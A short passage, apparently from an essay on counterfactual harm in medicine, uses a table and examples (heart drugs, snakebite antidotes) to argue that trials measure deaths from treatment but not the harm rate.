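| Without treatment, the 20 patients would have | Deaths from treatment | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All died | 20% | 0 |
| Half died, half lived | 20% | 10% |
| All lived | 20% | 20% |

Autopsies would give the same results in every row. An objection to doctors killing patients concerns the 20%, which a trial can measure, while an objection to patients ending up worse off concerns the harm rate, which a trial can't measure. Both objections apply to the example of the two treatments, so it supports a penalty for deaths from treatment at least as well as it supports a penalty for harm.

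An autopsy also can't reveal the harm when the cause of death looks the same under both actions. A heart drug might prevent heart attacks in some patients and cause them in others, and a pathologist might be unable to tell which attacks it caused. In the snakebite example, everyone who dies after the new antidote dies of venom, including the five in every 42 whom the old antidote would have saved.
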